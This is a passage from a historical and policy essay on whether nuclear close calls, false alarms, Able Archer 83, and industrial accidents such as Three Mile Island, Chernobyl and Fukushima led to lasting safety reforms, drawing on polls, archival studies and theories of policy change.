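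Pelopidas uses previously unexamined documents to study how France experienced the crisis and how its interpretation changed over time. France had been a nuclear power since 1960 but was not a party to the confrontation. He finds that the French case shows a particularly acute form of some sources of overconfidence that also exist in other nuclear states. He also rejects the common assumption that nuclear weapons automatically frighten leaders into caution. Michael Cohen rejects it too, and thinks caution has to be learned. But Cohen expects leaders to learn it from a crisis, whereas Pelopidas is concerned that people can come through a crisis and learn the wrong thing.

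Even commemorating the crisis can encourage complacency. The European Leadership Network's *Remembering the Cuban Missile Crisis with humility* warns that the crisis is so famous that people assume everyone has already learned the same lessons from it. But people remembered it differently, and Khrushchev came away with a reason to avoid another crisis that Schlesinger's readers did not have.

### How the public responded

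Surveys taken at the time of the crisis show less terror than Americans mostly remember. The National Opinion Research Center (NORC) at the University of Chicago had interviewed people in several Illinois towns in March 1962 for a project on mental health. Between 27 October and 4 November, its interviewers returned to two of the towns and spoke again to 547 of the same people. *In the Shadows of the Bomb* (Caplovitz 1963) reports the results.

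The share who had worried in the past week about the atomic bomb or fallout rose from 28% to 65%. People worried less than in March about other things, including money, health and death. Headaches, dizziness and other physical signs of anxiety hardly changed. People reported fewer pleasant experiences, but slightly more called themselves very happy. When asked how they had felt on first hearing of Kennedy's actions, 87% said they were glad that the country was being firm, and 7% said they were worried because his proposals were needlessly risky.

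Interviewers reached only 76 of these people in the first two days, while the outcome was still uncertain, so the survey may have missed the worst of the fear. Those 76 reported being less happy than the people interviewed later, but they had also been less happy in March. Without the March interviews, researchers would have wrongly attributed the difference to the crisis.

Smith (2003), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion*, calculates from the same survey that only about 4% of people took any step related to safety or survival. In a national poll the following January, 41% of Americans chose fallout shelters as the least important of eight issues facing the country.

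| What Americans told pollsters | Before | Soon after | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba is the country's most important problem | under 2% (August 1962) | 31% (November 1962) | 3% (September 1963) |
| A world war is likely within five years | 53% (September 1961) | no poll | 24% (April 1963) |
| A peaceful settlement with the Soviet Union is possible | 53% (January 1962) | 61% (December 1962) | 44% (August 1963) |
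| Approve of Kennedy as president | 61% (October 1962) | 74% (November 1962) | 56% (September 1963) |

Smith concludes that the outcome of the crisis left people less afraid of nuclear war. The fall from 53% to 24% probably overstates the effect, because the 53% dates from the Berlin crisis of 1961, and fear was already falling before the missile crisis. On a different question, the share who saw "much danger" of world war dropped from 49% in June 1961 to 37% a year later, months before the missiles were discovered. Still, in April 1963 only 5% expected a world war within a year, the lowest figure of the 1950s and 1960s.

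People who had watched the Soviet Union back down had some reason to think war was less likely. But they did not know about the B-59 or the tactical warheads, and they had heard the story mainly as an American victory. With their leaders' encouragement, they saw the crisis as a disaster that had not happened.

The polls also provide little evidence that the public pushed the two governments into their agreements. By August 1963, when diplomats signed the test ban, very few Americans were still concerned about Cuba, and fewer believed in a peaceful settlement than before the crisis. The few people who had managed the crisis kept working to prevent another after the public's attention had moved elsewhere, which fits Michael Cohen's view that fear has a special effect on those who experience it personally.

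Mueller's data, which cover a longer period, help explain why public fear passed so quickly. He collected about 200 polls taken since 1944 on whether Americans expected a world war, and compared them with the amount of hostile and conciliatory news on the front page of the *New York Times*. Expectations depended mainly on hostile events in the previous two to four months, and the sharpest peaks of fear were brief. In late November 1950, as Chinese troops entered the Korean War, the share who expected a world war within two years jumped from 37% to 58% within days.

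The Korean War had a more lasting effect. It raised expectations of a world war by about 14 percentage points beyond the level expected from hostile news alone, and Mueller estimates that this fear took years after the armistice to fade completely. A similar comparison for Cuba is impossible because pollsters hardly asked whether people expected a world war in late 1962 and almost stopped asking after 1963.

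## Did nuclear accidents and false alarms change policy?

Millions of people followed the Cuban Missile Crisis as it happened. Most other nuclear close calls involved an aircrew or a few officers on a night shift, and outsiders learned the details years later, if at all. As a result, often only the organization that had made the mistake could learn from it.

### Bombers carrying live weapons

In the late 1950s and the 1960s, the US Air Force's Strategic Air Command (SAC) kept up to twelve nuclear-armed bombers in the air at all times so that a surprise Soviet attack could not destroy them all on the ground. Specialists warned of accidents before the worst ones happened. In a classified 1958 report, Fred Iklé of the RAND Corporation, a military research institute, described how a weapon might explode by accident or without authorization and proposed safeguards. That year the armed forces were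 introducing "sealed-pit" bombs, which kept their nuclear material permanently inside instead of in a separate capsule. Records obtained by the National Security Archive, a Washington research group, show that the Joint Chiefs of Staff considered the risk of accidental detonation a "negligible factor".

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 lost a wing over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell from it. One broke apart on impact. The other landed almost undamaged, but five of its six safety devices had failed, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*. Two years later Defence Secretary Robert McNamara told a closed meeting that only "the slightest margin of chance" had averted a nuclear explosion. Newspapers had reported the crash, but not the failed devices. Six months after the crash, Strategic Air Command began a full-scale programme of armed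 flights called Chrome Dome, which Kristensen (2004) describes in *The Airborne Alert Program Over Greenland*.

In January 1966 another B-52 collided with a tanker aircraft while refuelling above Palomares in southern Spain. Conventional explosives in two of its four hydrogen bombs went off and scattered plutonium over farmland, and the US Navy spent weeks searching the sea for another. That year McNamara proposed cutting the flights, arguing that missiles and a new warning radar had made them largely unnecessary. SAC and the Joint Chiefs resisted, and according to an encyclopedia article on doc.surf, the two sides compromised on four bombers a day.

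On 21 January 1968, one of the remaining bombers was circling above Thule air base in Greenland to watch the base's missile-warning radar. If the radar went silent, the crew could say whether the cause was a technical fault or a nuclear war. Foam cushions that a crew member had brought aboard caught fire, according to *How a B-52 Crash in Greenland Became One of the Cold War's Worst Nuclear Accidents* (2026). Six of the seven men survived, but the plane crashed on the sea ice and spread plutonium from its four bombs. The next day, SAC ordered nuclear weapons off its airborne patrols.

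Denmark governed Greenland and banned nuclear weapons from its territory. Its government didn't know about the armed patrols and was less than 48 hours from an election. The American embassy urged Washington to say that the plane had been "diverted" to Thule, and according to Kristensen this lie became the official story. The State Department's *Editorial Note* describes four months of negotiations that led to a new agreement between the two countries. But Denmark did not publish a full inquiry into the flights until 1997.

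Policy did not depend on how close a bomb came to exploding, since SAC expanded the patrols after the near-detonation at Goldsboro. At the time, SAC still thought it needed them, and few people knew about the safety devices. By 1968 missiles had taken over much of the bombers' role, McNamara had already forced a cut in the patrols, and the plutonium left on an ally's ice could not be kept secret. The 1968 crash probably influenced when the armed flights ended more than whether they ended. SAC also kept armed bombers waiting on runways until President George H. W. Bush took them off alert in 1991.

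Nuclear weapons became safer. In 1968 the Pentagon set a standard that a crash or fire involving a new weapon should have no more than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a nuclear explosion. Engineers designed new safety devices to meet this standard, but some older weapons without them stayed in service for another two decades.

### False attacks and a dropped socket

On 9 November 1979 a technician at NORAD, the North American warning command, loaded a training tape into an operational computer, and screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles on their way. Missile crews went on their highest alert, bombers prepared for takeoff, and the president's emergency command plane took off without the president on board. After six minutes satellites had still detected no attack, and officials decided to take no immediate action.

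Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev asked President Carter what kind of mechanism allowed such incidents. Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, wrote in a secret letter that false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him. Government auditors had already criticized NORAD's computers in 1978. After the alarm, NORAD set up a separate site for testing software. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014) reports that NORAD also changed its rules in 1980 on the evidence needed to support a launch on warning.

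But the next false alarms had a different cause. NORAD checked its communication lines by constantly sending messages that looked like attack warnings, with the number of missiles set to zero. On 3 June 1980 a failing computer chip replaced some of the zeros with twos, and bomber crews started their engines. The same thing happened three days later. Engineers then changed the test message. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that Defence Secretary Harold Brown told Carter to expect another false alert, but assured him that "human safeguards" would prevent a crisis.

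The best-known story about these alarms may not be true. Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, said his aide William Odom woke him with a call reporting 220 incoming missiles, then 2,200, before finally telling him it was a false alarm. Lewis and colleagues date the call to June 1980, while the National Security Archive at first dated it to November 1979. Odom's notes from the time cast doubt on whether the call took place.

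In September 1980 an airman at a missile silo near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a socket that fell 70 feet and punctured a Titan II missile. The leaking fuel eventually exploded, killing one man and throwing the nine-megaton warhead into a ditch about 200 yards away, according to NTI's *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*. A leak at a Kansas silo had killed two airmen in 1978, and Senator David Pryor of Arkansas had been pressing for warning sirens. In 1981 the Reagan administration decided to retire the Titan II, and the last one left service in 1987. The accident strengthened the case for retiring the missile, but it was already old and the Air Force had newer ones.

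The next major false alarm came on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet satellite wrongly detected the launch of five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, was supposed to report an attack. He thought the Americans were unlikely to start a war with only five missiles, so he told his commanders that it was a false alarm before he could be sure. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the alarm. Petrov later said that his superiors reprimanded him for failing to keep his logbook up to date. Engineers corrected the system, but the public did not learn of the alarm until the 1990s.

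The Union of Concerned Scientists thinks the night could have ended very differently with another officer on duty. Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, points out that the General Staff in Moscow accepted Petrov's judgement immediately, and argues that commanders who expected an American attack would have challenged it. The General Staff's response makes war that night look less likely but, like NORAD's peacetime alarms, it is weak evidence of what would happen in a crisis.

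Russia's alarm over a Norwegian research rocket in January 1995 became public almost at once because President Yeltsin told reporters he had used his nuclear briefcase. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the right people in Russia. In 2000 the American and Russian governments agreed to build a centre in Moscow to share warning data, but it never opened.

| Event | Who knew at the time | What people had urged before | What changed |
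|---|---|---|---|
| Goldsboro, 1961 | The public knew of the crash, but not the failed devices | Safer weapons | Work on bomb safety continued, but armed flights increased |
| Palomares, 1966 | The public, within days | Safer weapons | SAC cut the flights, partly for other reasons |
| Thule, 1968 | The public, although Denmark was misled about the flight | Fewer armed flights | Armed flights ended |
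| NORAD alarms, 1979–80 | Officials, then the press and Congress | Better computers | NORAD changed its testing, messages and rules of evidence |
| Damascus, 1980 | The public | Sirens and safer silos | The Titan II retired by 1987 |
| Petrov's alarm, 1983 | A few Soviet officers | Unknown | Engineers corrected the warning system |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | The public, within days | Advance notice of launches | The two countries agreed on a shared warning centre but never opened it |

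### Sagan's test of two theories

The political scientist Scott Sagan used many of these incidents in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) to compare two theories of accidents. One of them, high-reliability theory, came from research on places such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, where people do dangerous work with few accidents. According to this theory, an organization can manage a hazardous technology safely if its leaders put safety first, build in backups, train their staff thoroughly and learn from errors.

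The sociologist Charles Perrow proposed normal accident theory in 1984, after studying the nuclear reactor accident at Three Mile Island. He argued that in very complex systems, small faults combine in ways nobody foresees. If the system is also tightly coupled, meaning that one failure quickly causes the next, the staff have no time to step in. Backups may not help, because they add more parts that can fail. Sagan extended the theory to how organizations learn from mistakes. Someone who reports a mistake risks blame, a command that investigates itself has reasons to find little wrong, and secrecy stops outsiders from checking.

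High-reliability theory predicts that after an accident, staff will report errors honestly and the organization will correct the underlying causes, so similar accidents become rare. Normal accident theory predicts that reports will be misleading, corrections will be narrow, and problems will recur in another form. Sagan chose to study nuclear weapons because high-reliability theory seemed especially likely to hold there. Nobody wanted an accidental nuclear war, and the military had plenty of money, discipline and time for training.

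He found many more close calls than he had expected, and concluded that normal accident theory explained them better. Thule was one of his main examples. SAC had sent the bomber to watch the radar base and guard against a false alarm. If the burning plane had hit the base, SAC would have lost contact with both at the same moment. If a bomb had also exploded, sensors would have reported a nuclear blast. Officers could reasonably have mistaken this for the start of a Soviet attack.

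The same patrol had worked as intended in November 1961. SAC lost contact with Thule and NORAD headquarters at the same time, feared an attack and ordered its whole alert force to prepare for takeoff. The bomber over Thule reached the base by radio, and SAC called off the alert. A single telephone switch in Colorado had failed. The Union of Concerned Scientists notes that AT&T had assured the government that the lines had separate backups when they did not. The incident could fairly be cited in support of high-reliability theory, because the bomber provided a working backup, but also of normal accident theory, because one failed switch cut both connections and triggered an alert.

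Secrecy did a lot to prevent learning from nuclear accidents. The Pentagon officially recognizes 32 serious accidents with nuclear weapons, but Eric Schlosser, a journalist who wrote a history of them, thinks the number is probably in the hundreds. Drollette writes in the 2023 introduction to a special issue of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the declassified reports Schlosser obtained describe accidents that shocked safety engineers at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for many of the weapons' safety devices. The engineers who were supposed to design against accidents apparently did not know about all of them.

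The obvious objection to Sagan is that no accidental nuclear explosion or nuclear war has occurred. The Union of Concerned Scientists accepts that this suggests the chance is small, and adds that in most past incidents only one or two of several safeguards failed. But the record is too short to be very reassuring. If all 32 official accidents had carried the same risk of a nuclear explosion, the absence of one would rule out only a risk above about 9% per accident, with 95% confidence.

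Historians cannot settle the dispute from close calls alone, but they can also check what the organizations did afterwards. The American record is mixed. NORAD and the weapons laboratories corrected particular faults, sometimes well, but were much slower to act on the general lesson that other faults would follow. Meanwhile, the Pentagon kept forces ready to launch quickly.

### How dangerous was Able Archer 83?

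From 7 to 11 November 1983, six weeks after Petrov's alarm, NATO rehearsed its procedures for using nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. In the script, the Soviet army invaded West Germany using chemical weapons, and NATO responded with nuclear strikes on eastern European cities. According to a popular account, Soviet leaders feared that the exercise was cover for a real attack and prepared to strike first.

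The story came from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain. He said that KGB headquarters had sent an urgent telegram on 8 or 9 November warning that preparations for an attack might have begun, but nobody has found the telegram. He also described Project RYaN, a Soviet effort to detect signs of a coming nuclear strike. The story became public in 1988, and Miles traces much of the later literature to four versions of Gordievsky's recollections.

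In 1983, Leonard Perroots, the senior intelligence officer of the US Air Force in Europe, saw Soviet-bloc forces raise their readiness and advised against raising American readiness to match. According to the National Security Archive (2025), he later reported that intercepted signals showed the Soviet 4th Air Army making "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". He set out his worries in a memo as he retired in January 1989, and the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board then investigated. It interviewed more than 75 people and concluded in 1990 that the United States "may have inadvertently placed" its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". In a February 1984 analysis, the Soviet General Staff also complained that NATO's exercises that year had become hard to distinguish from preparations for a real attack.

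Miles searched the archives of former Warsaw Pact countries and found that RYaN was still little more than a research project in 1983. East German military planners knew the exercise's script beforehand, and their best-placed spy at NATO saw no sign of preparations for war. When the Soviet Politburo met four days after the exercise, it discussed only domestic matters. Soviet-bloc forces ended their heightened alert on 9 November, the day the exercise moved to nuclear weapons, which is hard to explain if their leaders thought the exercise might hide an attack. Several former Soviet officials denied that there had been a war scare, and many Russian memoirists call the shooting down of a Korean airliner that September the most dangerous moment of those years.

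Miles is right to be cautious about the American evidence, because officials in Washington could have sincerely believed that Soviet leaders had panicked and been wrong. His own evidence also has gaps, since the KGB's archives are mostly closed and retired officials might not want to admit that they had been afraid. The National Security Archive (2018) has published other Soviet documents and argues that they show senior officials feared a Western first strike in 1983, though to varying degrees.

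The two sets of evidence partly concern different people. The Politburo seems unlikely to have been close to ordering an attack, but some air units may still have prepared nuclear weapons. In that case, the main danger would have come from an American response. A CIA memo on Perroots's warning accepted that another officer in his place might have recommended an alert, with possible "serious escalatory consequences". Perroots did not recommend one, but he apparently didn't know how far the Soviet preparations had gone.

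Secrecy has made the dispute worse. The National Security Archive spent 12 years getting the advisory board's report released, succeeding in 2015. The State Department published Perroots's memo in 2021 but later removed it from its official history, along with the rest of a 15-page appendix. A British intelligence report and a later article by the historian Gordon Barrass both gave the wrong dates for the exercise, 2 to 11 November, which Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017) corrected using a declassified Air Force report.

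### Why did Reagan turn to negotiation?

In March 1983 Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire". On 16 January 1984 he gave a much more conciliatory televised speech about the two countries' common interest in avoiding war, and in December 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty eliminating their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. The war scare is one of several competing explanations for this change.

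The strongest evidence that the scare influenced Reagan is his diary. On 18 November 1983, a week after Able Archer, he wrote that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that the United States should tell them nobody intended to attack them. In his memoirs, he recalled realizing that autumn that many Soviet officials feared an American first strike. But neither passage mentions Able Archer. Robert McFarlane, his national security adviser, recalled in 1988 that Reagan thought the Soviets were either strangely paranoid or pretending to be afraid, and that he should ignore them in either case. The diary is better evidence of what Reagan thought in November because he wrote it at the time.

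Reagan had other reasons to think about nuclear war. He had watched *The Day After* on 10 October, before the exercise began. On the day he wrote about Soviet paranoia, military leaders briefed him on the American plan for nuclear war, which he found sobering. The film, the briefing and the intelligence reports all reached him within six weeks, so a historian cannot separate their effects.

His advisers were already moving in the same direction. In the diary entry, Reagan also described talking with Secretary of State George Shultz about setting up a small group of experts on the Soviet Union to help open channels to Moscow. Shultz had wanted more contact for months, and had brought the Soviet ambassador to see Reagan in February 1983. Reagan had long disliked nuclear weapons. Miles notes that even in the "evil empire" speech, he called for reducing and one day eliminating the world's nuclear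 arsenals. By January 1984 Reagan could also say that his military buildup allowed him to negotiate from strength, and he faced an election that autumn.

Gorbachev helps to explain why the speech led to a treaty, but not why it was given, since it came 14 months before he took office in March 1985. Soviet negotiators had walked out of the talks on intermediate-range missiles in November 1983, and the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov died in February 1984. His successor, Konstantin Chernenko, was also ill and led the country for only about a year. Reagan needed a Soviet leader who was able and willing to make large concessions.

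The evidence suggests that fear of a misunderstanding gave Reagan another reason to do what he was already inclined to do. Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, argues that Reagan's belief in a Soviet war scare influenced policy whether or not the scare was real. He compares it with Nixon's mistaken belief that nuclear threats had ended the Korean War. A leader can learn from a near miss that never happened, and in this case the lesson may have been useful even if the scare was not real.

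The scare may also have affected how the two countries handled nuclear exercises. By the spring of 1984 some American officials thought it wise to tell Moscow about future ones. In another memo, Colin Powell, then an aide to the defence secretary, warned that others might see an exercise as a sign that the United States meant to use nuclear weapons. In 1989 the two countries agreed to notify each other before major strategic exercises, although by then relations had improved for many other reasons.

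### The alarm everyone saw

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a warning that a ballistic missile was approaching and that this was not a drill. An employee of the state's emergency management agency had mistaken an exercise for a real attack. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to people's phones.

Unlike the Cold War cases, this false alarm left a record of what ordinary people wrote as it happened. Nickolas Jones and Roxane Cohen Silver found that expressions of anxiety among Twitter users in Hawaii rose by about 3.4% every fifteen minutes until the correction. Researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that people first used Twitter mainly to share the warning, check whether it was true and express fear. After the correction, more of them criticized the authorities or said they had not known what to do.

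The reforms dealt with those complaints. Hawaii began requiring two people to send an alert and prepared a cancellation message in advance. The head of the agency resigned, and the state fired the employee. The false alarm did not change American nuclear policy, and there was little reason for it to, because the military's own sensors had shown no missile and nobody was considering a counterattack. Hundreds of thousands of people had briefly believed a missile was about to hit them, but the fault officials could see and fix was in the alert system.

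### Launch on warning

No false alarm has ended launch on warning, the policy that makes such alarms most dangerous. Under this policy, a country fires its missiles when sensors report an attack, before the enemy's warheads land. Defenders say that an enemy might otherwise hope to destroy land-based missiles in their silos. Critics, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, want the missiles taken off high alert so that a mistaken warning cannot lead to a launch within minutes. They point out that a missile, unlike a bomber, cannot be recalled after launch.

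Governments have mostly tried to reduce the danger of a mistaken launch while keeping the option to launch during an attack. In 1994 the American and Russian presidents agreed to stop aiming missiles at each other's countries in peacetime, but crews can restore the targets quickly. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review said the United States could still launch during an attack but did not rely on doing so. In the same review, the United States promised to keep a human involved in any decision to use nuclear weapons.

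Russia has broadened the circumstances in which it might use nuclear weapons. Its 2020 doctrine listed reliable information about a ballistic missile launch against Russia as one possible reason, and the 2024 revision added large attacks by aircraft, cruise missiles and drones. The Pentagon says China is also developing the ability to launch on warning. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. It limited how many weapons each side could deploy, but not how quickly either could launch them.

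## When do industrial accidents lead to lasting safety reform?

Industrial accidents usually leave visible victims and wreckage, so governments can rarely keep them secret as they did with false missile alarms. But some accidents have led to strict new laws within two years, and others to little more than hearings. The political scientists John Kingdon and Thomas Birkland have offered influential explanations for this difference, and neither thinks the size of a disaster alone determines whether reform follows.

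### Policy windows and focusing events

Kingdon interviewed people in and around the US government in the late 1970s about health and transport policy. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he describes problems, solutions and politics as three streams that develop mostly independently. Officials notice a problem when something goes wrong or a statistic gets worse. Specialists may have worked on solutions for years before anyone in power took an interest, and political conditions change for separate reasons, such as an election. An accident can open a policy window, a short period when people in power are ready to act, but reform follows only if a workable solution already exists and a sponsor, whom Kingdon calls a policy entrepreneur, connects it to the problem in time.

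The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill fits this account well. Congress had argued since the 1970s about who should pay for oil spills, and bill after bill had failed. The tanker ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, and by August 1990 Congress had passed a law that made shipowners pay more for spills and phased out single-hull tankers. Similarly, the hotline and the test ban were proposed before the Cuban Missile Crisis and adopted after it.

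Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents as focusing events. A focusing event is sudden and harmful, and the public learns of it at about the same time as officials do, so officials find it hard to keep the problem off the agenda. Birkland found that seismologists and engineers used earthquakes to argue for safer buildings, but hurricanes had no comparable group of advocates, so Congress talked mainly about relief.

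Birkland's next book, *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), examines whether such attention leads to learning. *Review of Lessons of Disaster* (Reiners 2007) notes that Birkland separates learning from policy change, since a government can pass a law without having understood anything new. Birkland found a discouraging example in American policy on natural disasters. After earthquakes in Alaska and California, Congress passed a law in 1977 to fund research on predicting earthquakes and reducing their damage. But *Lessons of Disaster* reports that between 1988 and mid-1996, the main federal programme for reducing future damage received less than 2% of what the government spent on general disaster relief. Communities could get the programme's money only after a disaster had struck them.

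In 1997 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) started Project Impact to help communities prepare for disasters. When a strong earthquake did little damage in Seattle in 2001, supporters credited the project, although the earthquake was also unusually deep. President George W. Bush's administration ended the project that year, calling it ineffective. Then the attacks of September 11 turned the government's attention to terrorism, and FEMA became a small part of the new Department of Homeland Security. Birkland thinks the country lost much of its progress on natural hazards as a result, so the response to one disaster undid some of what officials had learned from others.

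### Oil spills, reactor accidents and financial crises

Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017), in *Policy Shock*, collect ten case studies of how governments in the United States, Europe and Japan responded to disasters in offshore oil, nuclear power and finance. Some governments tightened standards or reorganized their regulators, and others made cosmetic changes that disguised inaction. In their concluding chapter, *Recalibrating risk* (2017), they argue that crises do not always lead to regulation. They suggest that mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy led to no significant change, whereas Congress created a programme against acid rain in 1990 without a preceding crisis. They deliberately chose fields in which some reform usually followed, so their cases can show how reforms differ but not how often a disaster leads to one.

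*Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (Balleisen 2014) lists conditions that separate significant reforms from cosmetic ones. One, which Kingdon also includes, is earlier work on reforms that had stalled. Others are how severe the harm was, whether there is an obvious villain, and whether people think the same thing could happen to them. Several disasters in a row can help, because they renew the pressure for reform and give experts another chance to refine their proposals. *Recalibrating Risk* (Wiener 2014) adds that an accident may cause a greater scandal in a safer society, because people no longer expect one.

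Balleisen also found that reform often takes a decade or more, because investigators need time to establish the causes and officials need time to write and enforce the rules. Few members of the public pay attention for that long, so he and his colleagues favour permanent investigators. Most disasters prompt a special commission that disbands after it reports. *Regulatory Disaster Scene Investigation*, a Bass Connections project at Duke University, examined permanent bodies such as the US National Transportation Safety Board. The board can only recommend changes, but it remains in place to investigate the next crash and can tell the public if someone ignored its earlier advice.

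### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. The operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water, and cut back the emergency supply. About half of the core melted, though little radiation reached the public.

Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators there made a similar mistake, but their reactor was running at low power and they found the open valve in time. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed both reactors, urged the company to warn its other customers, but no warning reached Three Mile Island.

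In December 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, American power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to prevent another. INPO sends experienced staff from other plants to inspect each plant, grades it, and circulates reports of incidents. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees explains why rival companies accepted this. They believed that an accident at the worst-run plant could shut down all the others, so each company had a reason to care about the others' mistakes. The companies' chief executives also heard one another's grades at private meetings, which embarrassed those with poor grades.

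American reactors had far fewer unplanned shutdowns in the following decades, but INPO was not solely responsible, since the government had tightened its rules and operators had better training. INPO's inspection reports are confidential, which encourages frankness but stops the public from checking its work. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only about a centimetre of inner lining. Signs of the leak had been there for years, and INPO's inspections had not stopped it.

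The Chernobyl accident in 1986 was far worse, and it changed public opinion much more than energy policy. West German support for the country's nuclear programme fell from 52% in 1982 to 29% shortly after the accident, according to Renn, a German risk researcher. Hoffman and Durlak (2016), in *The Shelf Life of a Socio-Technical Disaster*, counted one reactor closure worldwide in 1986 and 28 over the next four years. They attribute the increase largely to Chernobyl, though reunification also contributed to several closures in East Germany in 1990. World nuclear output still rose by about 40% between 1985 and 1990, as reactors already under construction began operating.

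The Chernobyl reactor was a Soviet design with flaws that Western reactors did not share, which gave Western officials a reason to think they had little to learn from the accident about their own plants. But operators outside the Soviet Union did learn something about cooperation, and in 1989 they joined Soviet operators in founding the World Association of Nuclear Operators, modelled partly on the US Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

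### Fukushima and its different lessons

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the outside power supply to Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant. About 45 minutes later, a tsunami roughly 15 metres high flooded the backup generators in the basements. Without power for cooling, three reactors melted down. The plant's defences were designed for a wave of at most 5.7 metres, although people had warned for more than a decade that a much larger one was possible.

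After the Fukushima nuclear accident, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission task force concluded in July 2011 that a similar sequence of events was unlikely in the United States. It made twelve recommendations, and the commission later required better protection against extreme events and better instruments for the pools that hold used fuel. French regulators demanded a "hardened safety core", meaning extra protection for the equipment needed in an emergency. *Climate policies after Fukushima* reports that British energy policy hardly changed.

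After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany closed eight reactors and set a date for closing the rest. Hoffman and Durlak ask why the accident had so much more influence there than in the United States or France. They argue that American and French officials distanced their own plants from Fukushima by describing it as a technical failure caused by an extraordinary natural disaster. Several things reduced that distance in Germany: a growing renewable energy industry was ready to replace nuclear power, antinuclear groups used the accident skilfully, and a government-appointed committee declared the matter an ethical one. Hoffman and Durlak also emphasize Germany's long history of ties with Japan, from nineteenth-century legal advisers to the Axis alliance. This is the weakest part of their explanation, because they give little evidence that voters had such ties in mind.

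Kingdon's account explains most of the decision more simply. The solution was ready, since an earlier government had passed a plan in 2002 to close every reactor. Chancellor Angela Merkel had extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years in 2010, which set off large protests months before the earthquake. An important state election was due two weeks after the earthquake. Merkel then sponsored the policy of closing the reactors, which she had just overturned.

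These governments had the same facts about Fukushima but disagreed about what it was an example of. If it was an example of a coastal plant with low defences and badly placed generators, the remedy was to move the generators. The Onagawa plant supports this reading, since it was closer to the earthquake but on higher ground, and its reactors shut down safely. Green politicians took the much broader view that people could not control nuclear power, even in a country as advanced as Japan. They could also cite the American task force, which found that many American plants lacked clear plans for a severe accident and relied on out-of-date information. The accident could not settle which reading was right, because that depends on how likely other, unforeseen failures are at other plants, and on how much risk a country will accept for low-carbon electricity.

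| Country | What followed Fukushima | Policy by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Eight reactors closed in 2011, the last three in April 2023 | No return to nuclear power |
| Japan | All reactors stopped, a new regulator took over, and some reactors later restarted | The government wants to use more nuclear power |
| France | Extra protection for emergency equipment, and a 2015 law to reduce the nuclear share | The law's target is gone, and new reactors are planned |
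| United States | New equipment and safety checks, no closures ordered | The government wants to quadruple nuclear capacity by 2050 |

Germany has kept its nuclear phase-out even though its government no longer believes in it. In March 2026 Chancellor Friedrich Merz agreed with European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen that leaving nuclear power had been a strategic mistake, but called the decision "irreversible", according to Environment Africa Magazine's *Germany's phase-out of nuclear energy irreversible, says Merz* (2026). In June a group of former plant managers disagreed, writing to the government that restarting reactors was technically feasible, according to *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026) from the industry news service World Nuclear News. In July every other party in parliament voted down a motion from the far-right AfD to return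 to nuclear power.

A reform can last because it is hard to undo, whether or not the lesson behind it was correct. In Clean Energy Wire's *Germany's new energy minister rules out return to conventional nuclear*, economy minister Katherina Reiche gives a reason that has little to do with safety: companies doubt that any decision to return would be permanent. They have reason to doubt it, because Germany decided to leave nuclear power in 2002, postponed its exit in 2010 and changed course again in 2011.

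### How airlines learned from near misses

Commercial aviation has done more than almost any other industry to learn from near misses, but its system for doing so began only after a crash. On 1 December 1974, a controller cleared TWA Flight 514 for its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington. The crew thought this meant they could descend immediately to 1,800 feet. The aircraft hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard.

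Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of clearance and narrowly missed the same mountain. They told their company, which warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard about it. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited controllers and pilots from every airline to report such incidents. Many distrusted the offer, because the FAA could also fine them or suspend their licences. So in 1976 the FAA arranged for the reports to go to NASA, which had no power to punish them.

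NASA removes names and other identifying details from the reports it receives before it shares what it has learned. If the FAA learns of an unintentional violation from another source, it usually waives the penalty for someone who reported it to NASA within ten days. Crimes and accidents do not qualify. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, also say that an organization must protect people from punishment for honest mistakes if it wants to learn from those mistakes.

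Collecting reports does not guarantee that anyone will act on them. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, used the records of American airlines from 1990 to 2007 to test whether safety improved after different kinds of event. Airlines learned from their own accidents and from those of other companies. They also learned from near misses that showed obvious signs of danger, but not from those that looked harmless. Dillon and Tinsley's experiments found the same difference between vulnerable and resilient near misses, but the airlines were experienced companies with full-time safety staff and a great deal to lose.

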